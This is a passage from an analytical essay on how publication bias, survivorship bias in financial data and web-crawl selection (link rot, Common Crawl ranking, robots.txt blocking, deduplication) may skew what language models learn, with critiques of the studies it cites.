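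But the timing is nearly all the evidence, because the abstracts don't show which researchers used AI or what they used it for. Bao and colleagues tested whether AI editing could be the cause by having Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements didn't change. This suggests that AI editing alone isn't responsible, though arXiv has little medical research. AI might instead lead researchers to choose questions with plenty of data, where even tiny effects are statistically significant.

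Researchers also choose which of a model's ideas to pursue. In the same study, 5,259 scientists rated hypotheses that models had proposed for the scientists' own papers. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how plausible it seemed as on how novel it was. A scientist who already expects an effect will probably find a hypothesis that denies it implausible, so scientists may not pursue the few null hypotheses that models propose.

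### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put numbers on how publication bias affects "AI scientists". These are systems that search the literature, generate hypotheses, run experiments or simulations, and review their own results. Chauhan starts by defining a "null result gap" for the published hypotheses in a field:

Δ = P(the literature presents the hypothesis as successful) − P(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

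For psychology, Chauhan takes the first probability to be 92% and the second to be 36%, a gap of 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan calls all three estimates rough, and chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented.

The 36% comes from *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which reports on replications of 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. Using 97% instead of 92% would make the gap 0.61. The gap also depends on what counts as a successful replication. By another of the project's measures, 47% of the original effects were statistically compatible with the replications, which would make the gap 0.50.

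A more serious problem is that a failed replication is different from an unpublished null result. Suppose every published finding in a field is true, and each replication has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. One replication in five would still fail, and the formula would give a gap of 0.2. Flexible analysis and differences between the people studied can also make replications fail. Publication bias contributes too, because it favors studies that overestimated an effect by luck, but the formula can't separate it from the other causes.

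Chauhan accepts that the gap has several causes, but replies that an AI system gets an overly positive picture of the field whatever the cause. That's a fair point about how far such a system should trust the literature, but the cause still matters when choosing a remedy. One of Chauhan's proposals, building databases of null results, would close only the part of the gap that comes from missing studies.

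### The amplification index

Chauhan then argues that an AI scientist would enlarge the gap at three stages: finding papers, writing about them and evaluating the results. Each stage gets a multiplier, and their product is the amplification index:

A = 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan calls these multipliers first-order estimates, and says that nobody has measured them in a working system. In each case, the evidence behind the number is about something else:

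- The 1.4 for finding papers rests partly on Franco and colleagues' result that strong findings are more likely to reach print. But that bias is already in the literature before any system searches it, so the index risks counting it twice.
- The 1.3 for writing rests on Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They found that three of the ten models they tested made scientific conclusions broader in 26% to 73% of summaries. A summary that turned "the drug did not help these patients" into "the drug does not help patients" would count as broader, and it would exaggerate a null result.
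- The 1.2 for evaluation rests on findings that models acting as judges favor longer answers and whichever answer comes first. Neither habit is a preference for positive results.

Bao and colleagues have more relevant evidence on how models evaluate hypotheses. The models they used as judges gave nearly every hypothesis a middling to good score, while human experts gave weak ones low scores. On a nine-point scale for novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average of 6.67 to hypotheses from models and 4.36 to those from the human authors. This is a good reason not to let models approve each other's hypotheses, but it doesn't show that models score positive claims higher than null ones.

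The index also can't be below 1, because Chauhan defines every multiplier as at least 1. A search tool that was especially good at finding failed replications would need a multiplier below 1. The definition therefore guarantees the conclusion that the stages don't reduce the bias.

Chauhan also multiplies the index by the gap in psychology, which gives 1.22, and explains that this isn't a probability, but it's hard to say what it is. Selection multiplies odds, as the first section showed, so it makes more sense to apply the 2.18 to the odds of a positive result. In a literature where 92% of results are positive, the odds are 11.5. Multiplying them by 2.18 gives about 25, or 96% positive. This would cut the share of null results in half, from 8% to about 4%.

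Researchers could measure the multipliers directly by giving a system a collection of papers with a known share of null results, then counting how many null results it finds, mentions in its summaries and accepts in review.

### Testing models on failed studies

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes two experiments on whether models overestimate success, but reports no results from either. In the first, models would read the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each trial's chance of success.

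The AUC-ROC, one of the proposed measures, wouldn't detect optimism. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful trial above a randomly chosen failure. Every forecast could be 20 percentage points higher without changing this score. Comparing the average forecast with the share of trials that succeeded would be a better test. The training data may also include the results of completed trials, which would make the models look better calibrated than they are.

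The second experiment would give models information about related trials before they made their forecasts. Some would see only successes, some only failures and some both, with or without an explanation of why the failures happened. The paper predicts that seeing only successes will make forecasts worse than seeing no related trials. The result would be useful for systems that search the literature, but the experiment would change only the prompt, not the training data.

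The paper also suggests comparing areas of medicine. If publication bias makes models too optimistic, they should make the largest errors in areas where the published success rate is furthest above the true one. This pattern would be better evidence of this effect than optimism alone, which could come from post-training.

Unpublished experiments are useful for testing a model's forecasts because the model is less likely to have read the results. But researchers tend not to publish experiments that found little, so even an unbiased forecaster would overestimate the effects in unpublished experiments and underestimate those in published ones. The fair test is the average error over a whole register such as TESS, including the experiments that nobody wrote up.

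Some evidence suggests that training on failures helps. The paper cites Toniato and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model predicted chemical reactions more accurately when its training included failed reactions. It also cites work from the same year in which a generative model improved by learning only from failed attempts.

The chemistry result is encouraging because predictions improved when the researchers changed the training data. But a failed reaction is an unusually clear null result, because the ingredients are known and a chemist can check the outcome. A null result in psychology may mean that there is no effect, that the sample was too small or that the experimenters made a mistake. A model trained on thousands of such reports would have to distinguish these cases, and the reports often don't contain enough information to do so.

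## Failed companies in financial text and tests

Researchers can measure survivorship bias in stock markets because exchanges' daily trading records include companies that later delisted. A company delists when its shares leave an exchange, usually because it went bankrupt, merged or went private. Researchers can calculate the returns on shares in all the companies that were on a market, repeat the calculation for those still listed, and take the difference as the bias. Few fields of science have a comparable record of unpublished studies.

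Survivorship bias could affect language models in finance in two ways. People who test a model may leave out failed companies, which would make the model's results look too good. The training text may also contain too little about failed companies, which could distort what the model believes. The evidence about the tests is much better than the evidence about the training text.

### A small-company index in India

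A backtest applies an investment strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned. Many researchers run backtests on the current members of a stock index, because index providers rarely publish lists of past members. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, measured the resulting error for the NIFTY Smallcap 250, an index of smaller Indian companies.

The index consists of the companies ranked 151st to 400th by market value. Ranse rebuilt its past membership from the exchange's daily files for September 2016 to September 2025, which include delisted shares. The files don't give the number of shares in each company, so at the end of each of 39 quarters, Ranse ranked companies by the value of their shares traded that day.

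By this method, 1,437 stocks belonged to the index at some point, and 252 belong to it now. A backtest on the current members therefore leaves out 1,185 stocks, or 82.5%. An equally weighted portfolio of the current members returned 26.17% a year, compared with 21.23% for the full set. Over nine years, an investment grows to 8.1 times its original value at the first rate and 5.7 times at the second.

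A short formula shows where such a gap comes from. Let m₁ be the average return of the stocks a backtest keeps, m₀ the average return of the stocks it leaves out, and P(S=0) the share it leaves out. The average over all stocks is m₁(1 − P(S=0)) + m₀P(S=0). Subtracting this from m₁ gives the bias:

bias = P(S=0) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here the bias is 4.94 percentage points and P(S=0) is 0.825, so m₀ is about 20%. This figure is rough because it ignores how long each stock traded, but it suggests that the missing stocks did quite well, and most of them had not failed. Ranse counts 232 as delisted and estimates that 476 grew too large for the index and 477 became too small. The delisted count is probably too high, because Ranse tracked ticker symbols, so a company that changed its name can count as dead. One of the paper's ten "worst dead stocks" is Crompton Greaves, which became CG Power in 2017.

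Companies that grew too large for the index can reverse the bias. When Ranse weighted stocks by size, the current members returned 2.01 percentage points a year less than the full set, because the companies that had outgrown the index had more weight. The current list also includes a different kind of hindsight, because some of its members were too small for the index in 2016 and nobody could have known then which companies would grow into it.

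The 4.94-point estimate is also less certain than it looks. Ranse reports that the method identified all 252 current members, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that selects 250. The value of the shares traded also varies a lot from day to day, so the rebuilt index probably changes its members more often than the real one did. When Ranse changed the size limits, the bias stayed between 4.5 and 5.3 points, but those versions used the same rough measure of size.

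### Testing language model traders over 20 years

Several research groups have built automatic traders from language models. Two of these traders, FinMem and FinAgent, read news and prices and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Their published tests each covered six months, with five stocks for FinMem and six for FinAgent. Such tests often use famous companies like Tesla and Amazon, which have done extremely well over the past 20 years.

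*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fairer test called FINSABER. It covers 2004 to 2024 and uses historical lists of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so it includes companies that were later delisted. At the start of each year, a fixed rule picks stocks from that year's list, such as five at random or those whose prices have recently risen most. Each trader then trades each stock separately and pays commission.

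The main measure is the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's return above that of a safe investment by the volatility of its returns. Li and colleagues compared the traders with several simple strategies, including "buy and hold" (buying a stock and keeping it). They first repeated the original test on four stocks, then tested the same four over a longer period, and finally changed the stocks. The table shows some of the results, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model in the original period.

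| Sharpe ratio | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2022 to April 2023 | −0.34 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Netflix, October 2022 to April 2023 | 1.33 | 1.70 | 0.49 |
| Tesla, all available years from 2004 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Netflix, all available years from 2004 | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| 91 randomly chosen stocks | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 84 stocks with recent price rises | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

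FinMem's developers had reported a higher Sharpe ratio than buy and hold for all four stocks, including 2.68 for Tesla. Over the longer period, FinMem only matched buy and hold on Tesla and did worse on Netflix. On the random stocks, buy and hold earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The models may have read about these years in training, which should have helped them.

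FinAgent earned a higher average return than buy and hold on the stocks whose prices had recently risen, 14.0% a year against 9.9%. But its average Sharpe ratio was much lower, which suggests that large gains on a few stocks raised the average return.

These results are strong evidence that the original tests were too narrow, but weaker evidence about survivorship bias, because much of the traders' advantage disappeared before any failed company was included. Extending the test period was enough to remove FinMem's lead on Tesla and Netflix, which both survived. The tests in the last two rows changed several things at once, including which stocks the traders received, how many there were and whether some later delisted.

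It's also unclear that leaving out failed companies would favor an active trader over buy and hold. A trader can sell a failing stock, while buy and hold keeps it as it falls, so including failed companies should give a good trader an advantage. Leaving them out makes both strategies look better, but choosing four famous stocks that were among the market's biggest winners has a much stronger effect. Over the long period, buy and hold earned an average of 22% a year on those four stocks, more than three times its return on the random ones. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite estimates that survivorship bias usually distorts annual returns by 0.1% to 0.9%.

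Some of the traders' weaknesses had little to do with which companies were in the test. FinMem traded so often that its commission ratio was five to nine times FinAgent's. Both traders took too little risk when the market rose, and they lost more than buy and hold when it fell. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buy and hold.

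Researchers could isolate survivorship bias by running the same traders over the same years with the same selection rule, once on today's S&P 500 and once on the historical lists. If the traders beat buy and hold by more on today's list, survivorship would be the likely reason.

Most researchers in the field don't discuss the problem. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025. Survivorship bias came up in only two of them (1.2%), while look-ahead bias, the use of information that wasn't available at the time of a decision, came up in 26.8%. Yet in the paper's survey of researchers and practitioners, 30 of the 50 who finished it rated survivorship bias as very or extremely critical.

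The count of two papers out of 164 probably exaggerates the neglect, since a paper on summarizing financial documents may have no reason to mention delisted companies. For papers that do need to mention them, Kong and colleagues propose that researchers include every company that investors could have bought at the time, report what share of the data comes from companies that later delisted, and give the results for those companies separately. Researchers should also avoid choosing companies by how much news coverage they get, because questions generated from the news afterwards rarely concern companies that went bankrupt.

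### Whether models prefer large companies

Kong and colleagues also argue that survivorship bias can get into the model itself if the training text contains too much about large, well-known and surviving companies. They cite two studies as consistent with this. Both found that company size affects models' output, but neither tested whether survival does.

*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by giving them equally strong evidence for and against buying each of 427 stocks. Another model had invented the evidence, and each piece predicted a price change of 5%. Each model had to say "buy" or "sell" ten times per stock, with the evidence in a random order. Any consistent choice had to come from something other than the evidence, such as what the model already associated with the company.

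The score was the absolute difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten. The table shows the average scores for the largest 25% and smallest 25% of the companies by market value.

| | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.45 | 0.38 |
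| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies, but the scores show only that most models answered more consistently about large companies. The score ignores the sign, so a model that answered "sell" ten times would get the same 1.0 as one that answered "buy" ten times. Even a model that answered at random would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1 wasn't very consistent about companies of any size.

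The study can't show a preference for survivors either, because all 427 companies had stayed in the S&P 500 for the previous five years. Lee and colleagues chose these companies because models were likely to know them well. They attribute the results to a "popularity effect", in which models form stronger opinions of large companies because there is more text about them. Even so, Kong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, list the study as one that "highlights survivorship bias".

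The second study, *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025), does measure which company a model prefers. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues gave four Qwen models pairs drawn from about 150 US companies and asked which was the better investment. They asked about each pair in both orders, recorded the probability the model gave to each company's ticker symbol, and averaged these probabilities into a confidence score for each company.

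The confidence scores correlated with market value at 0.45 to 0.50, and about as strongly (0.49 to 0.51) with free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid its running costs and investments. Profitability and growth were less strongly related to the scores. Because free cash flow is measured in dollars, it partly reflects a company's size as well as its financial health. At a correlation of 0.5, size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in confidence.

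Dimino and colleagues suggest that large companies are probably overrepresented in the training text, but they didn't measure this. The models may instead have been giving conventional, cautious advice, since their confidence tended to be lower for riskier companies. Another possible explanation is that many companies are large because their shares have risen, and a model trained on text about their success may predict more of it.

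The effect also depends on the task. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) put different company names into the same news story and asked models to score it. The correlation between the scores and the companies' market value was below 0.1 for every model. A model may choose the larger of two companies when it has no other information, but judge a news story on its content.

### Survival or fame

Fame is the simplest explanation for these results. CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) warns that companies with more media coverage, analyst attention and online discussion dominate the data that models learn from. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that seven models consistently favored certain stocks, such as Apple and Microsoft, even after attempts to remove the bias. Both companies are survivors, but they are also among the most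 famous in the world.

DeepSeek-V3 answered much more consistently about large companies than about small ones, while GPT-4.1 showed little difference. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), a later paper on adjusting investment preferences inside a model, describes the preferences that Lee and colleagues found as specific to each model. If the training text were the only cause, models trained on similar text should have similar preferences. Developers may use different text, or post-training may strengthen the preference in some models and weaken it in others.

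Failure can reduce coverage of a company without erasing it from the record. Suppose two companies each get 100 articles a year. One survives for 20 years and gets 2,000 articles. The other fails after five years and gets 500, plus 300 about its collapse. The corpus has 2.5 times as many articles about the survivor, although half of the companies failed. But more than a third of the articles about the second company are about its failure, so a model could learn a lot from them. The collapse of Enron, a large US energy company, produced far more text than most companies ever get. The missing failures are probably small companies that closed with little coverage, which makes the effects of fame and survival hard to separate.

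Missing coverage can also make models more optimistic. Kong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cao, Wang and Xiang, in which models trained in the US made overly optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies because of differences in the training data. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models always favored better-known companies. One possible reason is that bad news about a foreign company is less likely to appear in English, which would be closer to survivorship bias than to an effect of fame.

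None of these studies measured how much text there is about failed companies. Mozafari and colleagues' method of counting mentions in the OLMo models' open corpus could be used to do this. Researchers could take a list of S&P 500 companies from 2005, find out what happened to each one, and compare how often the corpus mentions survivors and failures that were the same size in 2005.

They could then test the models' beliefs. For each company that later failed, they would choose a survivor from the same industry with similar finances in 2005 and about as many mentions in the corpus. They would first show a model each company's 2005 accounts without its name and ask how well an investment in it would do. A company's fame couldn't affect the answer unless the model recognized the figures. If the model predicted higher returns on average than investors earned, its general picture of companies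 would be too optimistic.

Adding the names would then measure two other effects. If the model became more favorable to companies with many mentions than to those with few, this would be evidence that fame affects its judgments. Fame couldn't explain a shift in favor of the survivor over the failed company in the same pair, because both have equally many mentions. That shift would probably come from what the model had learned in training about what happened to them.

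A model's optimism about companies could still come from post-training, so researchers would also have to vary the training text. They could further train two copies of an open base model on equal amounts of old business news, leaving failed companies out of one set, and then ask both copies about unnamed companies that appeared in neither set. If the copy trained without the failed companies was more optimistic, survivorship in the text would be the cause.

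## Web pages that disappear or are never crawled

A company that fails usually stops paying for its website, and its own account of what went wrong disappears with the site. Researchers call the gradual loss of web pages link rot. It may affect language models much less than people browsing the web, because a crawler may have copied a page before it disappeared.

### Link rot

The best-known figures come from a Pew Research Center study, *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sampled about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl's archive for each year from 2013 to 2023, nearly a million in all, and tried to open every page in October and early November 2023. They found that 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 8% of those Common Crawl had copied earlier in 2023. Across the whole sample, 25% of pages were gone, about a third of them because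 the entire site had disappeared.

The researchers counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes. They counted a page as accessible if it took too long to load, or if it loaded but contained only an apology, so the true losses are probably higher.

*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Old Dominion University, found a far higher share of dead pages than Pew did. It covers 27.3 million web addresses that the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, first copied between 1996 and 2021. Only 35.3% still worked in 2023. Even among addresses from 2012 to 2021, about 60% no longer worked, while Pew's figures for pages from 2013 to 2021 range from 22% to 38%.

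Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Garg and colleagues counted pages that timed out as dead. Survivorship bias in Pew's sample is another likely reason. A crawl in 2013 picks up pages of every age, including many that had already lasted for years and were likely to last longer. Garg and colleagues dated each address from its first copy, so more of their pages were new, and new pages disappear fastest.

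They also estimated how long the dead pages had lasted. The median was 8.8 years for homepages but only 1.3 years for pages deeper within a site. These medians are too low for pages in general because they leave out every page that was still online. The researchers also had to exclude 6.4 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had copied only once. Many of those probably didn't last long, so leaving them out would push the medians up. The difference between homepages and deeper pages is large enough to hold despite both problems. An organization's homepage can stay online for many years after its old reports and announcements have disappeared.

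None of these numbers measures the share of text missing from a language model's training data. Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, so every page in the sample had already been archived, including the 38% that later disappeared. A developer who trains on the 2013 crawl can use a page that went offline in 2014 as easily as one that is still online.

Whether a corpus includes dead pages depends on which archive it is built from. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up Pew's pages in the Wayback Machine and found copies of about 38% of the dead pages from 2013. A corpus built from the Wayback Machine would lack the rest, all of which are in Common Crawl. The Wayback Machine had nearly all the pages from 2021 to 2023, but only because the Internet Archive had imported recent data from Common Crawl, where Pew had found the pages.

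A page that has disappeared from the web is missing from the training data if the developer uses only crawls made after it disappeared, or if no crawler ever copied it. Pages that were never copied can't be recovered later. Suppose a page has a 10% chance of being archived in each month it is online. If it stays online for six months, the chance that the archive gets at least one copy is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If it stays online for ten years, a copy is practically certain.

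Link rot therefore biases a corpus if some kinds of text disappear sooner than others. The clearest evidence that they do comes from Twitter. Chapekis and colleagues collected 4.8 million tweets as people posted them in the spring of 2023 and checked on them until mid-June. By then 18% were no longer publicly visible, including nearly half of the tweets in Turkish and more than half of those from accounts with the default profile picture. The lost tweets tended to come from newer accounts with few followers. This shows that survival depends on who is writing, although the lost text wasn't necessarily useful, since many of these accounts may have been spam. Neither study compared pages about successes with pages about failures.

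### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Even a page that stays online may never enter the archive. In the talk *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), one of the organization's engineers, explains that an average monthly crawl contained 3 billion pages, with links to more than 25 billion different addresses. The October 2026 crawl was smaller, at 2.16 billion pages.

The crawler therefore limits how many addresses it takes from each domain, such as stanford.edu. In 2022 it could take up to 35 million addresses from a top domain, but only 1,000 from a domain that ranked below about 64 million or that it had never seen before. The limits for domains in between followed a logarithmic scale. In *URL seeds?*, Allison (2024) asked on a public mailing list how the crawl now starts, and Nagel answered that the approach was still the same apart from minor changes in weights and thresholds.

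The ranking comes from harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach a domain by following links from the rest of the web:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), summed over every other domain u

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to its score, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no route to v adds nothing. Take a web of only five sites, one of which belongs to a founder who has written about the failure of a startup:

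| Site | Links to | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | University | 4 |
| University | Newspaper | 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2.5 |
| Founder's site | Newspaper | 1 |
| Blog | Newspaper, founder's site | 0 |
| Forum | Newspaper | 0 |

The university and the founder each have one incoming link. The university's link is worth more because it comes from the newspaper, which all the other sites link to. The founder's link to the newspaper does not raise the founder's score. If the newspaper covered the startup and linked back, the founder's score would rise from 1 to 3.

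The score doesn't depend on a page's content, but pages that get more attention score higher, and attention tends to go to success. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* explains that the project uses this measure, harmonic centrality, because it is harder for spammers to manipulate than PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search engine.

A limit of 1,000 pages doesn't affect a founder's 20-page site once the crawler has found it. The limit matters more for a large forum that few other sites link to. Common Crawl also warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. Its crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host (a single server name, such as en.wikipedia.org), so a 14-day crawl could fetch at most about 240,000 pages from each host, which is a small share of a very large site.

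The crawler also doesn't log in to sites, which rules out private groups and most text behind paywalls. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) adds that Facebook and other big social media platforms have blocked the crawler for years. People may well discuss failures more openly with friends or colleagues than on a public page, but crawl data can't show whether they do.

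Baack and Nagel suspect that the crawl overrepresents English. The crawler runs from Virginia and requests pages in American English, so a multilingual site may send it the English version. English made up 46.6% of the crawl's pages in 2022, according to Nagel. That share isn't obviously too high, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, classified the million most visited websites and found that 50.5% were mainly in English. They also found that a recent crawl broadly resembled those websites in its mix of languages and subjects, but had less adult content and more German.

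### Training on central and peripheral sites

A site's position in the network of links may affect what a model learns from it. In *Hubs or Fringes?*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested this with a method they call WebGraphMix. They scored 13.9 million hosts in Common Crawl by their position and trained models on different selections of pages. The larger models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on about 28 billion tokens each.

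One measure was betweenness centrality, which is high for a site that lies on many of the shortest routes between other sites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for training sets chosen by this measure.

| Training text | Science and facts | Common sense | Symbolic reasoning | Average of 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 34.2 | 57.3 | 19.0 | 39.8 |
| Central sites | 33.9 | 56.7 | 19.9 | 39.4 |
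| Peripheral sites | 35.4 | 57.4 | 19.8 | 40.0 |
| Half central, half peripheral | 35.4 | 59.5 | 21.4 | 41.4 |

Models trained on peripheral sites scored higher on factual questions than models trained on central ones. Badoni and colleagues conclude that peripheral sites contain specialized knowledge, that models learn more general patterns from central sites, and that a model benefits from both.

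This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a random sample also contains central and peripheral sites. If the half-and-half mixture really is better, the gain must come from changing the proportions, perhaps by leaving out the sites in the middle, and it isn't clear why that would help. The gain may also be partly due to chance. With Katz centrality, the other measure, the average scores were 40.5, 39.5, 40.8, 41.0 and 39.2 for mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% central text. A real effect would probably be smoother, so differences of a point may not mean much. In models with about 400 million parameters, the best mixture beat random pages by only 0.1 points.

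The researchers also combined the position scores with a classifier that rates each document's quality. Every combination beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, whether it favored central sites, peripheral sites or a mixture. Perhaps the classifier alone was too strict, and any second criterion would have helped by letting in more varied text.

The experiment is valuable because it changes only the selection of the training text. However, all the text came from Common Crawl, so the "periphery" consists of obscure sites that the crawler had found. Badoni and colleagues also measured how many questions the models answered correctly, not whether the models overestimate how often projects succeed.

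### Sites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers don't have to comply, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these files.

Refusing AI crawlers became common after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that site owners could block its crawler, GPTBot. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced the change through old copies of robots.txt files for sites in three open corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organization's crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly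 45%.

These figures overstate what any one developer would lose, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one crawler. Of the tokens from C4's largest sources, 25.9% came from sites that blocked OpenAI, 13.3% from sites that blocked Common Crawl, and 1.0% from sites that blocked Google's search crawler. The figures show what a developer would lose by crawling the same sites again. The blocks removed nothing from C4 itself, which comes from a crawl in April 2019.

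Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025. The share was 25.2% among the top thousand and only 4.0% among shopping sites. They also checked 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, had assessed for accuracy and political leaning.

| News outlets | Share that blocks GPTBot |
|---|---|
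| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed | 8.4% |
| Low | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

A crawler that obeyed these files could copy 44.6% of the accurate outlets and 96.3% of the inaccurate ones. By the odds formula from the first section, this would more than double the number of inaccurate outlets per accurate one (96.3 / 44.6 = 2.2). The ratio of inaccurate to accurate text could change by more or less than this, since some outlets publish far more than others.

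Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this effect in FineWeb, an open corpus that the company Hugging Face makes by cleaning the English text in Common Crawl. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from highly accurate news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while hyperpartisan sources on the left and the right gained share. The timing fits the rise in blocking, but comparing two releases can't rule out other causes, such as changes in how much each outlet publishes or in how Common Crawl divides its crawling among sites. The researchers found no general decline in quality. The share of FineWeb that a model rated as educational grew from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

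Older crawls still contain much of the text that newer ones can't collect. More than 20% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, took from crawls before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl. A model trained on both may therefore have learned about 2019 from better newspapers than it did about 2025. However, Common Crawl (2025) has published a list of publishers' legal opt-out requests, and a developer who honored them retroactively would lose the older copies too.

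Companies that pay for access can collect pages that others can't. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly refuse others. The corpora that outsiders can study may therefore be more skewed than those used to train some commercial models.

Some sites also refuse crawlers in ways that their robots.txt files don't show. *Web Crawl Refusals* (2025) searched the text of pages in a Common Crawl snapshot and found that at least 1.68% of sites had served the crawler an explicit refusal instead of their content. Terms of service are stricter than robots.txt files. Longpre and colleagues found that sites with 45% of C4's tokens restrict crawling in their terms, but most crawlers ignore those terms.

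Refusals may not keep growing as fast as they did in 2023. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), which studies the websites of young software companies, summarizes earlier research that found an initial surge followed by slower growth. The same research found a small but increasing number of sites that explicitly invite AI crawlers. Businesses have good reason to want chatbots to know about them. Longpre and colleagues expect crawls that respect robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media and towards the websites of organizations and shops. Few companies say much about their failures on their own websites, so this shift would probably make a new corpus more optimistic about business, although neither Longpre and colleagues nor Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested for this.

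### Repeated copies and deduplication

A page that stays online and continues to allow crawlers can enter the archive many times. Baack reports that in 2023 about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl had appeared in earlier ones. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 479 million of the crawl's 2.10 billion pages were at new addresses, so more than three-quarters were repeat visits.

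Suppose again that a page has a 10% chance each month of entering the archive:

| | Online for six months | Online for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one copy | 47% | Almost 100% |
| Average number of copies | 0.6 | 12 |

If a developer keeps every copy, ten-year pages get 20 times as much weight as six-month pages. If the developer keeps one copy of each page, the ratio falls to about 2, because 53% of the six-month pages never reached the archive. Deduplication can therefore correct most of this bias, but not all. The real crawler samples pages less evenly than the one in this example because it favors central domains, though it also gives priority to pages it hasn't visited recently.

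Developers usually want to remove near-copies as well as exact ones, since a page's date or advertisements may change between crawls. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used a technique called MinHash, which splits each document into overlapping five-word phrases. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of phrases that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either.

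Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long. Instead, a hash function assigns a number to each phrase in a document, and the program keeps only the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s. FineWeb's developers used 112 such functions in 14 groups of 8, and treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one group:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

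Two documents with a similarity of 0.75 have a 77% chance of matching, while at 0.5 the chance is only 5%.

The developers first removed duplicates across all of their more than 90 crawls. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, deleting any document that resembled one they had already kept. The oldest crawls lost more than 90% of their text. This left about 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of them did hardly any better than one trained on text with no duplicates removed.

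To find out why, the developers took a crawl from late 2013, in which only about 31 billion tokens had survived. They trained one model on 28 billion tokens of the surviving text and another on the same amount of text that the process had deleted, after removing duplicates from the deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. When the developers read samples, they found that the surviving text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting.

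The order of the deletions explains much of this. If a good page from 2013 was still online in 2023, the process kept the newer copy and deleted the old one. The page stayed in the corpus, but the 2013 crawl was left mostly with text that no later crawl had picked up. Some of those pages had gone offline, some had changed, and some were still online but the crawler had not returned to them. On average, this text was worse than the text that kept reappearing.

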